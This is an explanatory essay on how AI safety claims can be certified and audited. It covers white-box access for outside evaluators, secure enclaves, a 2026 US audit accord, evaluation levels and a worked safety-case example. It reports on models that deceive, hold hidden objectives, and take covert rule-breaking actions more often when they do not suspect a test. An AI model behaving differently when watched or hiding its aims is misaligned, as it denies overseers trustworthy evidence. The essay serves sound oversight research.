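Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the gap may be partly deliberate. Regulators in other fields often require a company to follow a careful process because nobody can prove the outcome. If so, the problem is less the laws than how people interpret compliance. A buyer who hears that a model "meets EU requirements" may conclude that somebody has shown it to be safe.

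The paper's comparison of claims and evidence is more useful than its ratings, and it doesn't depend on them:

| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Is internal evidence necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or errors stay within stated bounds | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

The "yes" for bias and errors assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system receives in use. The last column shows what is necessary but may not be sufficient, and current internal tools often miss hidden objectives. The table also omits the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as helping to make a weapon. Tests can refute that claim but not prove it.

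### What outside auditors can see

Outside evaluators usually depend on access that developers grant voluntarily, and most can only question the model and read documents about it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this access is no longer enough because models can recognise tests. In an experiment with OpenAI's model o3, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted reasoning of that kind. Evaluators who can only send messages cannot run this experiment, because it involves editing the model's reasoning as the model works.

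Apollo wants evaluators to have at least the following:

- the model's raw written reasoning
- its activations
- the ability to train it further
- versions with weaker safeguards, which may reveal tendencies that safety training suppresses

It also proposes *access parity*, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. The EU code of practice already treats written reasoning and, where appropriate, activations as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators.

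Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from these changes. It also goes too far in telling evaluators to assume that awareness of testing materially affects every black-box result, since some models mention a possible test without changing their behaviour. But parity with the developer is a sensible minimum, because without it an auditor could not repeat the developer's checks, and any certificate that relied on them would be weak.

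Developers worry that deeper access could let somebody steal a model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a form of access that lets auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. Auditors could run their analyses in a *secure enclave*, isolated hardware that protects the data inside it, with confidentiality agreements as a further safeguard. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer auditors to work at the developer's premises but consider this unfeasible for now. They point out that European law already gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code.

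Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial of such an audit. The developer would state a claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and supply three kinds of internal evidence:

1. A probe detects from the activations when a request calls for refusal.
2. An intervention shows which parts of the network the refusals depend on.
3. A comparison shows that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

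An outside verifier would repeat each analysis in an enclave, with a fixed amount of computing time, and publish the result even if unfavourable. Parts of this are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but running the largest models in current enclaves would be prohibitively expensive. The trial is also limited to claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases. This excludes the claims that most concern Seth and Sankarapu, such as "has no hidden objective", because nobody has a set of test cases for them.

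In the United States, outside audits of the largest developers may soon become routine. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they agreed in December:

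| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

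Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start before the companies have standards to audit against, since those are due a month later.

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one aim of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is closer to an absence claim than anything in Article 55 or SB-53. An auditor could certify that the controls exist and that they stopped a stated share of staged break-in attempts. Certifying that no model will ever get past them would require much stronger evidence, such as a proof about the network that confines the model.

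### Tests as a veto

Behavioural tests are much better at justifying a decision to withhold a model than a decision to release it. For example, a developer might find in testing that a new model deceives people and goes beyond the tasks users have authorised.

This behaviour is reason enough to hold the model back, even if the developer does not know what causes it or whether the model has a hidden objective. Evaluation awareness also casts less doubt on a bad result than on a good one. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, but that suspicion usually gives it no reason to behave badly. The main exception is a model that takes risks because it thinks nothing in the test is real, and such a model could still be dangerous in use.

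If the model passed, the tests would show only that it met the developer's own standards on those tasks. SB-53 can give such a veto some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty. But the developer can weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Which system did the tests cover?

A certificate also has to identify the system that the evidence covers. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that any claim about alignment should name the level at which someone gathered the evidence:

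| Level | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights and what training has done to them |
| Response | Outputs for fixed inputs |
| Interaction | Conduct over a longer exchange, such as asking for missing details |
| Deployment | The whole system at work, including its users, rules and human oversight |

In one example, two hospital systems use the same model with identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Because the two systems behave differently, testing the model alone cannot show what either will recommend for a patient.

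Vishwarupe and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability. An examiner who knew the model's complete input-output function and everything each hospital feeds into it would not have this problem, because both systems run their inputs through the same function. In practice, examiners have results from only a finite set of tests, which may not include any inputs like those a particular hospital's software produces.

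Two trained coders examined 16 sets of alignment tests and found none that scored whether a model helps its users check its answers. In a separate experiment with three leading models, the same instructions to support such checking raised one model's score to the maximum and had no effect on another's. A developer therefore cannot assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with its replacement.

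### Two certificates for one system

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. The format makes it harder to hide a weak inference behind a large amount of testing, because the author has to write the inference down.

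Imagine an assistant that reads patients' notes and warns the pharmacist if a doctor has prescribed a drug to which the notes record an allergy. Here are two certificates for it:

| | Modest | Overreaching |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Version 3.2, with its current instructions, in ten named hospitals | The assistant |
| **Claim** | With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 recorded allergies to a prescribed drug. It gives a false warning for about 2% of other prescriptions. | It is safe, puts patients first and has no hidden objectives. |
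| **Evidence** | For a year it read live prescriptions while pharmacists worked as usual without seeing its warnings. Two other pharmacists then read the notes and found 3,000 patients with a recorded allergy to a prescribed drug. It had warned about all of them. | It caught all 3,000 allergies and scored 96% on a test of medical ethics. An audit of its activations found no sign of deception. |
| **Argument** | With no failures in 3,000 cases, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 0.1%. The cases came from ordinary use, so the assistant had no sign that it was being tested. | A system with bad aims would have revealed them. |
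| **Level** | Response | Not stated |
| **Limits** | It does not cover allergies missing from the notes, or whether pharmacists act on the warnings. It lapses if anyone changes the model, its instructions or the format of the notes. | None stated |

The modest certificate could still be wrong if both pharmacists overlooked the same oddly worded allergy, or if doctors changed how they write notes once they relied on the assistant. But a critic can see where to look for such mistakes, and an auditor with access to the records can repeat the count. The false-warning figure matters too, because an assistant that warned about every prescription would never miss an allergy.

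The overreaching certificate uses the same 3,000 cases. Its evidence may be entirely accurate, but it doesn't support the conclusion. An assistant with a hidden objective could catch every allergy if missing one would not serve that objective. The ethics score measures answers to fixed questions, and the assistant might give those answers without caring about patients. The certificate doesn't define "safe", so nobody could say what would count against that claim.

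The audit of the activations could still go into the modest certificate as a separate entry. It would list the tools used, the time spent, and how often the same tools find objectives researchers have planted in similar models. If the tools miss four in ten, readers can judge how little reassurance a clean result provides.
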